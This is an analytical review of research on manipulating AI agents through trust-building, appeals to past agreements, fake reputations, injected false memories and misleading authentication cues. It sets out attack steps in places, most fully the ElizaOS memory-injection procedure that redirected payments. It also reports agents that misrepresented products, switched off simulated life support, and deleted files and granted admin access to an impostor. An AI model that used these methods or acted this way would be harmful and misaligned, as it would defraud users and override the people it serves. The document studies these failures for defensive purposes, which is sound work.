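Sometimes an attacker's only history with an agent is that the agent has complied with its earlier requests. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could make payments, read messages and look up passwords in simulated applications. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, posed as someone the user might trust, chatted to build trust, asked for a small payment and then worked up to larger ones. The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Across the 11 models tested, attack success in Chinese ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B.

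Every attack in the main experiments included trust-building, so the success rates show how vulnerable the assistants were to the whole approach, but not how much the early conversation contributed.

Some results suggest that gradual escalation increases the damage. In one recurring pattern, an assistant pays a fee of 50 yuan and later agrees to send more than 3,000. He and colleagues attribute this to assistants judging each payment separately, without considering the total. When the attacker's messages also contained blunt commands to ignore safety rules, Qwen3-8B gave way about as often (86.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3%), but its average loss fell from 3,536 to 891 yuan. The researchers think the commands cut the escalation short, because the model either quickly agreed to pay a small amount or refused outright. If so, gradual escalation mainly affected how much the attacker obtained,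 at least for this model.

The researchers also compared their own attack plans with plans written by language models. Against Qwen3-8B, the researchers' plans succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set of generated plans. The generated plans lacked gradual escalation, but they also asked for implausible sums and mentioned nonexistent personal details, so the gap can't be attributed to escalation alone.

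### Reminding an agent of an earlier agreement

Boots tested a reminder separately from the history it referred to. The experiments used the event-brief task and a similar one about a resource's type, location and quantity. All the agents, including the adversarial peer, ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Of the study's 1,260 episodes, 240 concerned earlier agreements.

As in the event-brief case described earlier, the agent first agreed to prepare a brief and have it checked, and the peer later proposed releasing it without the user's approval. The two versions in the main comparison had the same agreement, earlier dialogue, proposal and permissions. The peer's message ended with a neutral sentence in one version and an appeal to the earlier agreement in the other.

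The agent made an unauthorised request to release the brief in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%) without the appeal and in 58 of 60 (96.7%) with it. In 32 cases it made the request only with the appeal, and in no case did it make the request only without it. The rate rose from 56.7% to 100% for event briefs and from 30% to 93.3% for resource briefs. The appeal changed only what the agent asked to do, and its final decisions about the evidence were correct and properly supported in every case.

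The neutral sentence may also have affected the result. It asked the agent to review the proposal on its merits, which encourages critical thinking, so some of the difference could come from removing that sentence rather than from adding the appeal. Testing a third version with neither sentence would show how much.

The experiment gives no evidence that the agreement alone made the agent more compliant. In another set of 60 cases with no earlier exchange, the agent made the unauthorised request every time. With an agreement but no appeal to it, the agent did so in fewer than half. The comparison is imperfect because the rest of the preceding dialogue also differed. The agreement may have lowered the rate by reminding the agent to be careful, since it stated limits such as marking claims as verified only when they had support. If so, the same history could make an agent more cautious or more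 compliant, depending on what a peer later says about it.

In a further version, the agent only acknowledged the peer's opening message, without agreeing to anything. Unauthorised requests fell to 4 of 60 because the agent was failing to do its job. It never asked for the research and checking that the task required, and in 38 cases it marked claims as verified without support.

A peer's claim of authority had no measurable effect on how the agent treated evidence. The agent never marked an unsupported claim as verified, either in the 60 cases where the peer claimed to be the verification coordinator or in the 60 where it did not. If each set of cases is treated as a random sample, zero in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

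These results don't show that appeals to an agreement are more powerful than claims of authority. The agreement test measured requests to act without permission, which this model made readily, while the authority test on evidence measured something the model never did. Boots's other authority test, on unapproved requests, had no room to show an increase.

### How far the result from one small model extends

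The 60 cases in Boots's agreement test were variations on two fictional tasks, run on one model with its reasoning mode switched off. The estimated increase of 53 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 42 to 65, which reflects only the variation among those cases and does not measure how much the effect would vary between models. The adversarial peer could also send only certain kinds of message, so the experiment does not show what a less restricted attacker could achieve.

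Qwen3-4B made unauthorised requests in all 60 cases without an earlier exchange, which shows that it had a poor grasp of permission to begin with. A reminder might have much less effect on a more resistant model, especially one that almost never makes such requests. In the SEA benchmark, Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, gave way five times as often as GPT-6 on the Chinese tasks.

TACT-Bench gives some reason to expect an effect in stronger models, because failures increased in all six assistants it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But its attackers had both a real history and instructions to use it. Repeating Boots's comparison on those models, keeping the history fixed and adding or removing only the reminder, would show whether they share this weakness.

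### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Relying more on a partner who has been right before is often reasonable, because a good record helps separate competent partners from careless ones. The record is much less useful against an attacker who deliberately behaves well until it is good enough to exploit.

Suppose that 10% of the peers an agent might meet are malicious. Honest peers give a correct answer 95% of the time, while malicious ones are always correct at first because they want to build trust. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a peer is malicious after *n* correct answers in a row is

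$$P(\text{malicious} \mid n \text{ correct}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95^n}$$

An honest peer that answers correctly 95% of the time has a 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, chance of giving five correct answers in a row. Out of 1,000 peers, 100 are malicious and all of them pass this test, along with about 696 of the 900 honest peers. Five correct answers therefore raise the probability that a peer is malicious from 10% to about 12.6% (100 out of 796), because some honest peers make ordinary mistakes. If the pattern continued, the probability would be about 24% after 20 correct answers and would pass 50% after 43.

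Suppose instead that 10% of peers are careless rather than malicious and give a correct answer only 60% of the time. A careless peer has a 7.8% chance of giving five correct answers in a row. After such a run, the probability that the peer is careless falls from 10% to about 1.1%. The run is therefore good evidence that the peer is competent, but no evidence that it has good intentions.

The rise to 12.6% depends on attackers being more accurate than honest peers. A careful attacker could make mistakes as often as honest peers do, and the probability that a peer is malicious would then stay at 10% however long the record became. A good record lowers that probability only if attackers are less likely than honest peers to produce it. For example, if half of the attackers act maliciously from the start instead of giving five correct answers first, a peer that has given five correct answers has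 only a 6.7% chance of being malicious.

The reassurance a record provides therefore depends partly on how much effort an attacker needs to build it. Writing five correct pages about a piece of business software takes some research, but once the pages are online, they can help any number of agents with almost no further effort. The stakes of the next request also matter. If there is a 12.6% chance that the peer is malicious and about to strike, a $10 payment carries an expected loss of about $1.26, which an agent might reasonably accept for the sake of cooperation. For a $10,000 payment, the expected loss is about $1,260, even though the peer's record is the same.

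## Reputation scores and false records of past cooperation

Agents often have to deal with peers they have never worked with. They may then rely on a rating based on other parties' experience, a memory shared by several agents or users, or an earlier conversation that the peer quotes. These are only accounts of past cooperation, whereas an agent that a partner has repeatedly helped has experienced it directly. An accurate rating can still be a poor guide to what the peer will do next, and a shared memory or quoted conversation can describe events that never happened.

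### How ratings become a score

One standard way to turn ratings into a score is the beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. If a peer has *r* good ratings and *s* bad ones, its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

This score is the probability that the next job goes well, assuming the peer behaves consistently and every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any ratings arrived. A peer with no ratings scores 0.5. A peer with 9 good ratings and 1 bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83, while a peer with 90 good and 10 bad scores 91/102, or 0.89. Both have 90% good ratings, but the formula keeps short records closer to 0.5.

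A dishonest peer can exploit the assumption of consistent behaviour. Suppose it does 200 small jobs well and then steals from its next customer. Its score falls from 0.995 to 0.990, so the customer after that sees almost no difference. The formula also gives every rating the same weight, even if the good ratings came from $5 jobs and the bad one from a $5,000 theft.

Designers can give older ratings less weight. If each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a very long run of good ratings counts as only 10 ratings, and one theft lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.83. But bad ratings fade too, so after 20 more good ratings, the theft counts about an eighth as much as a new rating.

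A peer with a bad record can also start again under a new name. A peer with 3 good ratings and 7 bad ones scores 0.33, and a new identity would raise its score to 0.5. Starting newcomers on a lower score would remove this advantage, but honest newcomers would then find it harder to get work.

Someone who controls several identities can have them rate one another. A new peer needs only 18 good ratings, and no bad ones, to reach a score of 0.95. If the attacker's own identities pose as the 18 customers, the attacker keeps any payments for the jobs, minus fees. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that software can create and coordinate such identities automatically. They discuss ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The proposal gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public list of feedback, but it doesn't tie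 the identifier to an accountable person or company. Anyone can therefore see which accounts left the feedback, but not whether one person controls them all.

Genuine ratings have a different weakness, because they reflect only what customers notice. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a marketplace where language models write the product listings and the platform sees complaints but cannot inspect the products. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. They also assume that buyers check trusted sellers less. With the paper's settings, a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. The same false claims would then draw fewer complaints against a seller with a good score, which would help keep that score high. The assumption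 that buyers check trusted sellers less is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not measure it in real buyers.

### When cheating pays more than a good reputation

A good score brings in business, which gives an agent a reason to protect it. The same business also gives the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can either serve its customers honestly for a fee or take a large share of the money they have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. For an agent whose reputation changes very slowly, their result can be rearranged into a condition for staying honest:

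$$(\theta-f)v \;\le\; k+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,f\,(v-v_0)$$

Here *v* is the value of the business the agent handles in each period, θ is the share it could steal and *f* is the share it earns as a fee. The left side is the one-off gain from stealing. On the right, *k* is the cost of a new identity and *v*₀ is the business a new identity attracts. The last term adds up the fees the agent would lose in later periods, where β is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. This version of the condition assumes that the agent has no deposit to forfeit and would behave honestly after restarting.

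The paper's illustrative values are θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, *k* = 0.05 and *v*₀ = 0.01, on a scale where an agent with a perfect reputation handles 1 unit of business. If that unit is $1,000, the agent can earn $60 in fees or steal $700, so stealing brings in an extra $640 immediately. A new identity would cost $50 and attract only $10 of business, so the agent would lose $59.40 in fees in every later period.

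With β = 0.95, the lost fees are worth $1,129 today and stealing costs $1,179 in total, so the agent does better by staying honest. With β = 0.9, the lost fees are worth $535 and the total cost is $585, so stealing pays. β is lower when customers arrive less often, because the agent has to wait longer for each fee.

The less patient agent (β = 0.9) would have stayed honest with a weaker reputation, because stealing is profitable only when it handles more than about $446 of business per period. Each extra dollar of business adds 64 cents to the gain from stealing but only 54 cents to the value of future fees. A customer who chooses the agent with the best reputation may therefore be choosing the one with the strongest reason to cheat. At β = 0.95, more business instead gives the agent more reason to stay honest, because each extra dollar adds $1.14 to the value of future fees.

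Changes to the rules can also reverse the result. At β = 0.9, raising the cost of a new identity from $50 to $106 would keep the agent with a perfect reputation honest. So would a $100 deposit that it forfeits if it steals, ignoring the cost of tying up that money. But if the market gave newcomers $500 of business instead of $10, even the more patient agent would gain by stealing.

Forcing a dishonest agent to restart is a stronger penalty than letting it keep its name with a lower score. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, stealing was generally profitable in more situations if the agent kept part of its reputation afterward. The earlier example, in which the score fell only from 0.995 to 0.990, is an extreme case of an agent keeping its reputation after a theft.

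A high score can also weaken an honest agent's incentive to do good work. In a version of the model where agents never steal, an agent's optimal effort falls as its score rises, because raising the score further brings in less extra business. Optimal effort rises as the record gets longer, because a good score attracts more business when more evidence supports it.

These dollar amounts illustrate the model and are not estimates of a real market. The model assumes that the agent calculates its long-term profit correctly and aims only to maximize it, which may not be true of a language model.

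### What language-model sellers planned and did

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with 10 sellers and 10 buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They ran the market five times, for 10 rounds each. Sellers had instructions to maximise their total profit. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3, or for $8 if the seller advertised it as high quality. Lying therefore earned a seller $6 per product, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could then leave a good or bad rating.

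In every round, the researchers also interviewed each seller about five hypothetical situations, each with two possible answers. They kept the interviews out of the sellers' memory so that the questions would not affect later behaviour.

| Situation described in the interview | Share of answers that chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| This is the final round, and the seller's reputation is about to be deleted | 100% |
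| The seller has many bad reviews and can restart under a new identity | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened, and buyers know nothing about the seller | 43.4% |
| The seller can cut prices to build up a high score quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16.2% |

These are shares of the 100 answers per question in each run, so the second row doesn't mean that 63.4% of sellers planned to change identity. The questions were also leading. The question about a new identity described every seller as having earned bad reviews through fraud, whatever its actual record. The question about the final round removed any future penalty for cheating, so a seller instructed to maximise profit had little reason to choose the honest answer. Sellers couldn't set their own prices in this market, so they couldn't have carried out the price-cutting plan as described.

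The sellers' actions give better evidence. Sellers restarted under a new identity 10.6 times per run on average, or about once per seller, and advertised 26.2% of their products as better than they were. In another set of runs where ratings were also the only check on sellers, they misrepresented about 13% of products this way (45.8 of 357). The rules favoured lying about every product, so the sellers cheated much less than a perfect profit-maximiser would have.

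The sellers' unanimous interview answers were also a poor forecast of how many low-quality products they would sell in the final round. In the second set of runs, they offered an average of 48 low-quality products in the first round and between 10 and 13 in each later round, including the last. They may have labelled more of these products falsely towards the end, and they did discuss deception more in their written reasoning during the last three rounds. Human sellers do seem to behave worse before leaving a market. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

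The simulation cannot show whether ratings kept the sellers honest. Buyers had more than enough money and bought every product on offer, including those from sellers with bad ratings, so neither a bad rating nor a new identity affected a seller's sales. The sellers' instructions did mention that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so the sellers may have been trying to protect their ratings anyway.

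Lei and colleagues also tested a market where sellers could back a claim about quality with a deposit. A buyer who received a worse product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, which was $8 for a high-quality claim. With deposits, falsely advertised products fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. The penalty applied to each false claim separately, so it worked as well in the last round as in the first. But when sellers had first read a message about a price war, deposits made little difference, reducing false products only from 9.8 to 8.0 per run.

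Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a false claim reduces the seller's future sales. Their sellers invented product features at rates of 63% to 80% when competing for customers, despite an instruction to be honest. They invented far fewer once doing so lowered their reputation and sales, but only when a short reminder told them, after their score fell, to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not lead sellers to correct themselves in the same way. Language models may therefore fail to respond to an incentive like the one in *Tempting the Agent* unless something draws their attention to it.

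### How a false memory enters a shared record

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS stores conversations from all its users and applications in one database. When an agent receives a new request, the software adds parts of this history to the agent's context window.

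This allows an attack called memory injection, in which someone plants a false record for the agent to act on later. Patlan and colleagues demonstrated it as follows:

1. The attacker sends the agent a message on Discord, a chat service. It ends with an ordinary question, but the earlier part imitates the layout of the agent's stored conversations. This part contains invented exchanges in which an administrator changes where payments should go and the agent agrees.
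2. The agent answers the ordinary question, and nothing appears to be wrong.
3. The software saves the whole message in the shared database, including the invented exchanges.
4. Later, a different user asks the agent on X to send cryptocurrency to a particular address. The software retrieves the recent history and adds it to the context window.
5. The model treats the invented exchanges as part of its own past and sends the money to the attacker's address.

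The researchers used a test currency with no real value. The user who made the payment request never saw the attacker's message, which had arrived on a different service.

The attack worked because nothing in the system checked who had written each part of the history. The attacker had sent only one message, but once it was in the database it looked like several messages from different people. Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that identified the source of a text by its style instead of its tag. The false record also included an agreement the agent had never made, whereas in Boots's experiments a peer reminded an agent of one it had really made.

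In a later version of the paper, Patlan and colleagues note that the false record continues to affect the agent even if every later message is harmless. An attacker who can write to the database directly doesn't need to send a disguised message. Patlan and colleagues demonstrated this on a separate agent, again redirecting a test payment. Direct access is harder to obtain, but where several agents share a memory, one compromised agent could plant false records for all the others.

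### Quoted conversations and other people's history

A peer can also quote or summarise an earlier conversation in its message. If the original exchange is no longer in the agent's context window, the agent cannot check the peer's version from memory. An invented conversation can still influence an agent, as the prewritten scripts in the Ghent study did. Those scripts looked like part of the actual conversation, but a quotation arrives inside the peer's own message, so the software can still identify it as the peer's account. ElizaOS lost this distinction when it stored the message and later retrieved it as history.

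Software can detect an invented exchange by comparing the quotation with its own log of the conversation. A real exchange would still need the separate checks on evidence and permission.

A genuine history can also mislead an agent. Patlan and colleagues first got an ElizaOS agent to send them a small amount of real cryptocurrency by asking for it in a reply on X. They stopped this attack by marking replies as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in them. But if the agent's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, the attacker's request succeeded again, and none of the prompt-based defences on X blocked it. The attacker had forged nothing and had no history of cooperation with the agent. The researchers attribute the attack's success to the owner's earlier transfer making the new request look like normal activity.

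### How often agents act on false memories

To measure the problem more systematically, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 135 multi-step tasks, using 564 malicious instructions. They placed the same core instructions either in outside data the agent read, as in an ordinary prompt injection, or in text presented as the agent's memory of its past plans and actions.

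Injecting false memories worked better than prompt injection on all four models, even though the prompt injections had more persuasive wording and used the user's name. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable of the four, prompt injection almost never succeeded, but memory injection succeeded in 55.1% of cases. More capable models resisted both attacks better, but their resistance to prompt injection improved much more.

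Telling the agents to ask for the user's confirmation before any financial transaction did not solve the problem. Some false memories suggested that the user had already approved the action, and agents often went ahead without asking. They treated a record of approval as the approval itself, although anyone able to write to the memory could have added that record.

The 55.1% figure measures only the last stage of an attack. The researchers placed the false memories in the context window themselves. A real attacker would first have to get a record stored, and the software would then have to retrieve it at the right moment. The researchers also included text stating that the software had retrieved the memory for the current task, which gave the model a reason to rely on it. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may have very different rates.

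Training can greatly reduce this reliance on false memories. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, on a mixture of ordinary tasks and tasks containing false memories. The success rate of 121 memory injections fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. All the tasks took a single step, so it is unclear whether the trained model could still use genuine memories well in longer work.

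## Authentication signals and what they do not prove

The false memories on ElizaOS worked because the system did not check who wrote them. Authentication can confirm the sender, but the message may still be inaccurate or request something nobody has permitted. In 2026 experiments, some language models still acted more readily on messages that carried a sign of authentication or came through a trusted channel. However, the clearest increases came when the sender or channel also had authority, and in one test a verified identity made a model more cautious.

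### What a signature or a login establishes

A digital signature relies on two keys, which are long numbers that the sender's software generates together. The sender keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Suppose the fact-checking service in the event-brief case signs a report that a venue holds 117 people:

1. The service's software computes a hash of the report, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
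2. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends the report and the signature together.
3. The agent's software computes the hash of the report it received.
4. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash. In practice, only someone with the private key could have produced a signature that fits.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this report. To conclude that the service signed it, the agent's operator also has to know that the public key belongs to the service and that nobody has stolen the private key. A valid signature does not show that the message is recent, so an attacker could resend last month's signed approval (a replay). Developers prevent this by including a date, a recipient and a specific action in the signed text. Even with all these protections, the reported capacity may be wrong, because the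 service can sign an incorrect number.

With a platform login, the account holder proves its identity to the platform, for example with a password, and the platform issues a token, a long random string. The platform then attributes every message that arrives with that token to that account. Other users never see the token, so they depend on the platform's record of who wrote what. The login confirms the account's fixed ID number, but many platforms also let users choose a display name. If two accounts can use the same name, it does not show which of them sent a message.

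### A check and a claim that a check took place

A language model cannot reliably verify a signature by reading it, so ordinary software has to check the signature and put the result in the context window, perhaps as a line such as "sender verified". A sender can type the same line, so its wording does not show that a check took place. The line is evidence only if the software writes it somewhere senders cannot write, and the model can tell that place apart from the message. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge the source of a text by its style, so even a properly separated label may not be enough.

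Models sometimes reject faked signs of authority. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refused more than 14 variations of messages formatted to look like administrator commands and changes to its safety settings. The agent replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". But the messages also asked for things the agent might have refused anyway, such as instructions for stealing a car, so the result does not show that the agent would reject a false label on an ordinary request.

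### Identity in current agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, uses OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The agent's application asks an authorisation server for a token to use a named service. After the user logs in and agrees, the server issues the token, and the application sends it with each request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, the authorisation server establishes who is asking and what they are allowed to do. The service then checks whether the token is valid there and whether its own policy allows the request.

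In its July revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires applications to name the intended service when they ask for a token, and requires services to check that a token is meant for them. Without this check, a dishonest service could use a token it had received to access another service in the user's name. The protocol also discourages an older procedure that let applications register themselves automatically. The preferred replacement identifies an application by a web address that hosts a description of it. This can show that the application's developer controls the address, but not that the developer is honest.

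These protections apply only where developers use them. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that it was still optional in the revision current in September 2026. A token may also permit actions that the user has not approved. In the event-brief case, the agent might hold a valid token for publishing on the organisation's website although nobody had approved this brief. The website would accept the request, and the agent would be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

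In A2A, a protocol that connects agents to one another, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file describing what it does and how to contact it. Version 1.0 lets the publisher sign the card. To check the signature, software fetches the public key from a location that accompanies the signature, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An attacker could therefore sign a card with their own key, point to that key, and pass the check. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, operators need a policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, and what to do when someone revokes a key.

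The signature on an agent's card does not cover the messages the agent sends later. For those, *A2A Protocol*, AI Era's guide to the standard, quotes a rule that servers must authenticate every incoming request. The credentials travel in headers, separate from the message text, so a sender cannot create a credential by claiming to have one in the text. But this also means the receiving model gets the result of the check only if the software passes it on.

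Adoption of the signature scheme seems uneven, since it is optional and systems can ignore it. According to a draft posted in early 2026 at the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, current A2A systems do not verify agents' identities cryptographically. The draft is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Shapira and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with identity, authorisation and security among its priorities.

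### Authenticated delegation

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested how models respond to signs of authentication. In their example, an agent handling a $100 expense claim receives a message saying that the claim is approved. It can pay, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. The researchers ran each task twice with exactly the same text. The official record, which the agent could not see, confirmed the message in one version and contradicted it in the other.

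The delegation experiment used 24 tasks to compare unsigned messages with ones that carried an authenticated identity and delegated authority, meaning that someone entitled to approve the action had passed that right to the sender. Two models produced valid results. When the claim was false, authenticated delegation raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose the action by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points (8 to 10 tasks), depending on the condition, and the rate for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia, by 33.3 to 37.5 points (8 to 9 tasks). The rates rose by similar amounts when the claim was true, and the gap between true and false claims never exceeded 4.2 points, or one task.

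Authenticated delegation could not have helped the models tell true claims from false ones, because the text was the same with and without the credential, and the credential was as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. The experiment measured how much more the models relied on a message when it came with the credential.

Whether such an increase is harmful depends on how often authenticated claims are false. Suppose the rate at which an agent acts on these claims rises by 37.5 percentage points, and it receives 1,000 of them, of which 5% are false. The agent then takes about 356 more justified actions and 19 more unjustified ones. If half of the claims are false, it takes about 188 more of each. An attacker who has obtained a credential can raise the share of false claims by choosing when to use it.

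The experiment also cannot show that identity alone had any effect, because Zhu and colleagues changed identity and authority together. Some of the increase may be appropriate, because an agent has good reason to act on an approval from someone authorized to give it.

### Five cues without permission

A separate experiment tested signs of authentication that gave no permission to act. It used 60 tasks, each in a true and a false version, with five kinds of message and three models. This table gives the share of cases in which two of the models chose the protected action:

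| What accompanied the claim | Nemotron, claim false | Nemotron, claim true | Llama 4 Maverick, claim false | Llama 4 Maverick, claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unsigned) | 50.0% | 56.7% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Wording that claimed authority | 50.0% | 46.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| A verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope credentials | 0% | 0% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
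| Irrelevant details in a similar format | 83.3% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5, the third model, never chose the action. That was defensible in every case, since none of the messages gave permission. It also means the experiment could not detect whether any of the cues made Claude more cautious.

For Nemotron, a verified identity reduced the rate on false claims from 50% to zero (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 37 to 63 percentage points). The rate on true claims also fell to zero, so the model became more cautious but no better at spotting false claims. Stating the sender's identity without stating any permission may draw attention to the missing permission. But irrelevant details in a similar format raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, so the model was also reacting to something about the presentation. Zhu and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall to identity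 verification itself.

Llama acted on almost every claim, with or without a verified identity, so verification could hardly raise the rate. When the credentials were out of date or out of scope, it acted on only nearly half of the claims, so it was evidently able to use a defect stated in the text.

Wording that claimed authority had no clear effect on any model, much as Boots found with claims to be the verification coordinator. The largest change was a 10-point drop in Nemotron's response to true claims. The true and false versions had the same text, so the differences of up to 7 points between them roughly indicate how much the rates vary by chance.

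Claude's results in the two experiments suggest that authority matters more than identity. Claude acted more often when delegation was authenticated, but its rate of acting stayed at zero when the sender had a verified identity without permission. However, the experiments used different tasks, which could also explain the difference. Separating the effects of identity and authority would require testing all four combinations of them on the same tasks.

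### Valid proof of a false claim

Organisations often require approval from more than one person. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker would have to compromise to produce a valid approval for a false claim:

$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

Here *x* is the action and 𝒬ₓ is the set of groups whose signatures are enough to approve it. The authority cut is 1 if one manager can approve a payment alone, and 2 if any two of three managers can approve it together. The definition assumes that each signer controls a separate credential and that honest signers do not approve false claims. If two managers share a password, compromising one credential may be enough.

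The researchers then varied how many signers the attacker had compromised. When one signature was enough, Claude never requested the protected action on a false claim if no signer was compromised, but did so in 40% of cases if one was. When two particular signers both had to approve, the rate stayed at zero with one compromised signer and rose to 33.3% with two. Claude was therefore vulnerable mainly when the approval was genuine under the rules but the claim was false. When any two of three signers could approve, two compromised signers raised the rate to only 3.3%. But Claude also requested the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true, a level of caution that would make the approval system almost useless.

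Nemotron requested the action in 40% to 50% of cases even when no signer was compromised and no valid approval for the false claim could exist. In another experiment, which gave four models invalid approvals, Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of cases and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The software that carried out the actions checked each approval and blocked all of these requests, as its rules guaranteed.

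The software could not protect against a valid approval for a false claim. In a test of Llama, an attacker with too few compromised signers never succeeded, and one with enough succeeded every time. Llama was the only model in that test because Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary check that excluded some cautious responses. The result therefore shows how the mechanism works but is weak evidence about models in general. All the tasks were synthetic, and the study does not estimate how often such failures happen in real systems.

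### Telling an agent that a channel is trusted

A developer can also give authority to a whole communication channel. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked to kill?*, changed how an agent's system prompt described a channel while keeping the attack text the same. The agent ran the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat and had instructions to keep its four crew members alive. It worked in shifts of four simulated hours. From the seventh shift on, the readings from one communications link came with a message arguing that the crew's survival was not this agent's responsibility. The attacker could not change the sensors or operate the equipment.

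In the trusted condition, the prompt described the messages as the agent's own commission, which it should treat as its assignment. In the peer condition it described them as communication from a peer, and in the untrusted condition as text of unverified origin that was not an order. The table gives the number of episodes in which the agent switched off at least one of the three life-support units that the attack targeted:

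| Model and version of the prompt | Trusted | Peer | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original | 16 of 16 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6, three variants, extended | 16 of 17 | 2 of 24 | Not tested |
| Grok 4.6, original | 7 of 7 | 7 of 19 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.6, extended | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7, extended | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-6, three variants, extended | 1 of 33 | Not tested | Not tested |

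The extended prompt added a harmless checking procedure for use in other tests. Claude Sonnet 5 never switched off life support in 13 episodes across the three conditions.

"Trusted" here referred to the channel's authority, not to authentication of the sender. Habdank did not test a channel whose sender was genuine but had no right to change the agent's duties. An agent that followed the trusted channel was also following its developer's description of that channel, although this conflicted with the instruction to protect the crew, and the prompt did not specify which instruction took priority. The experiment therefore measures what an attacker gains from access to a channel that already has authority, and does not isolate the effect of knowing who sent a message.

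With samples this small, the true rates could differ considerably from the observed ones. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the 95% confidence intervals are 81% to 100% in the trusted condition, 30% to 70% in the peer condition and 10% to 47% in the untrusted condition. The trusted rate is clearly higher than the other two, but the peer and untrusted rates may be similar. Grok 4.7's rate fell from six out of six to none out of six in the peer condition, but its true peer rate could still be as high as 39%.

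The peer rate also varied with the set-up. GPT-5.6 Luna gave in to the attack in half of the peer episodes with the original prompt, while the three GPT-5.6 variants together did so in only 2 of 24 with the extended prompt. The prompt, the attack scenarios and the mix of variants all changed together, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one of them. With the original prompt, a heading above the attack text called it the agent's commission in all three conditions, which may have weakened the untrusted description. A further 12 Grok 4.6 episodes with a neutral heading showed no sign that the heading mattered.

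Habdank chose the attacks for their effectiveness and tested mainly on Grok during development, so the rates don't estimate how often a typical attack would work. Habdank also selected the statistical tests after seeing the data. GPT-6 did much better, but it was retested with an attack that had worked on GPT-5.6, and an attack designed for GPT-6 might succeed more often.

The total number of shutdowns also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Luna later turned life support back on, which it did more often in the lower-trust conditions. Life support was still off at the end of 15 of the 16 trusted episodes, 5 of the 20 peer episodes and 1 of the 17 untrusted episodes.

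### An impostor accepted and a warning dismissed

Real systems must identify a sender before they can apply any rule about authority. Shapira and colleagues examined this in a live test in February 2026. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make AI agents fail in any way they could. The agents had their own email accounts, could run commands on a computer, and talked to people and one another on Discord. Each agent had an owner with control over it.

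In one case, a researcher changed her Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner, Chris. The agent had already refused her suspicious requests in one channel, and when she tried again there, it noticed that her account ID had not changed and refused again. She then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent could not access its earlier suspicions there and accepted her as Chris. It followed her instructions to delete files that held its memory and settings, change its own name and give her administrative access.

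Discord had authenticated the researcher's account correctly throughout, but the agent failed because it relied on the display name instead of the ID. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's standing instructions so it can make the same comparison in every channel. This would work within Discord but would not identify the owner on another platform, where the owner has a different ID.

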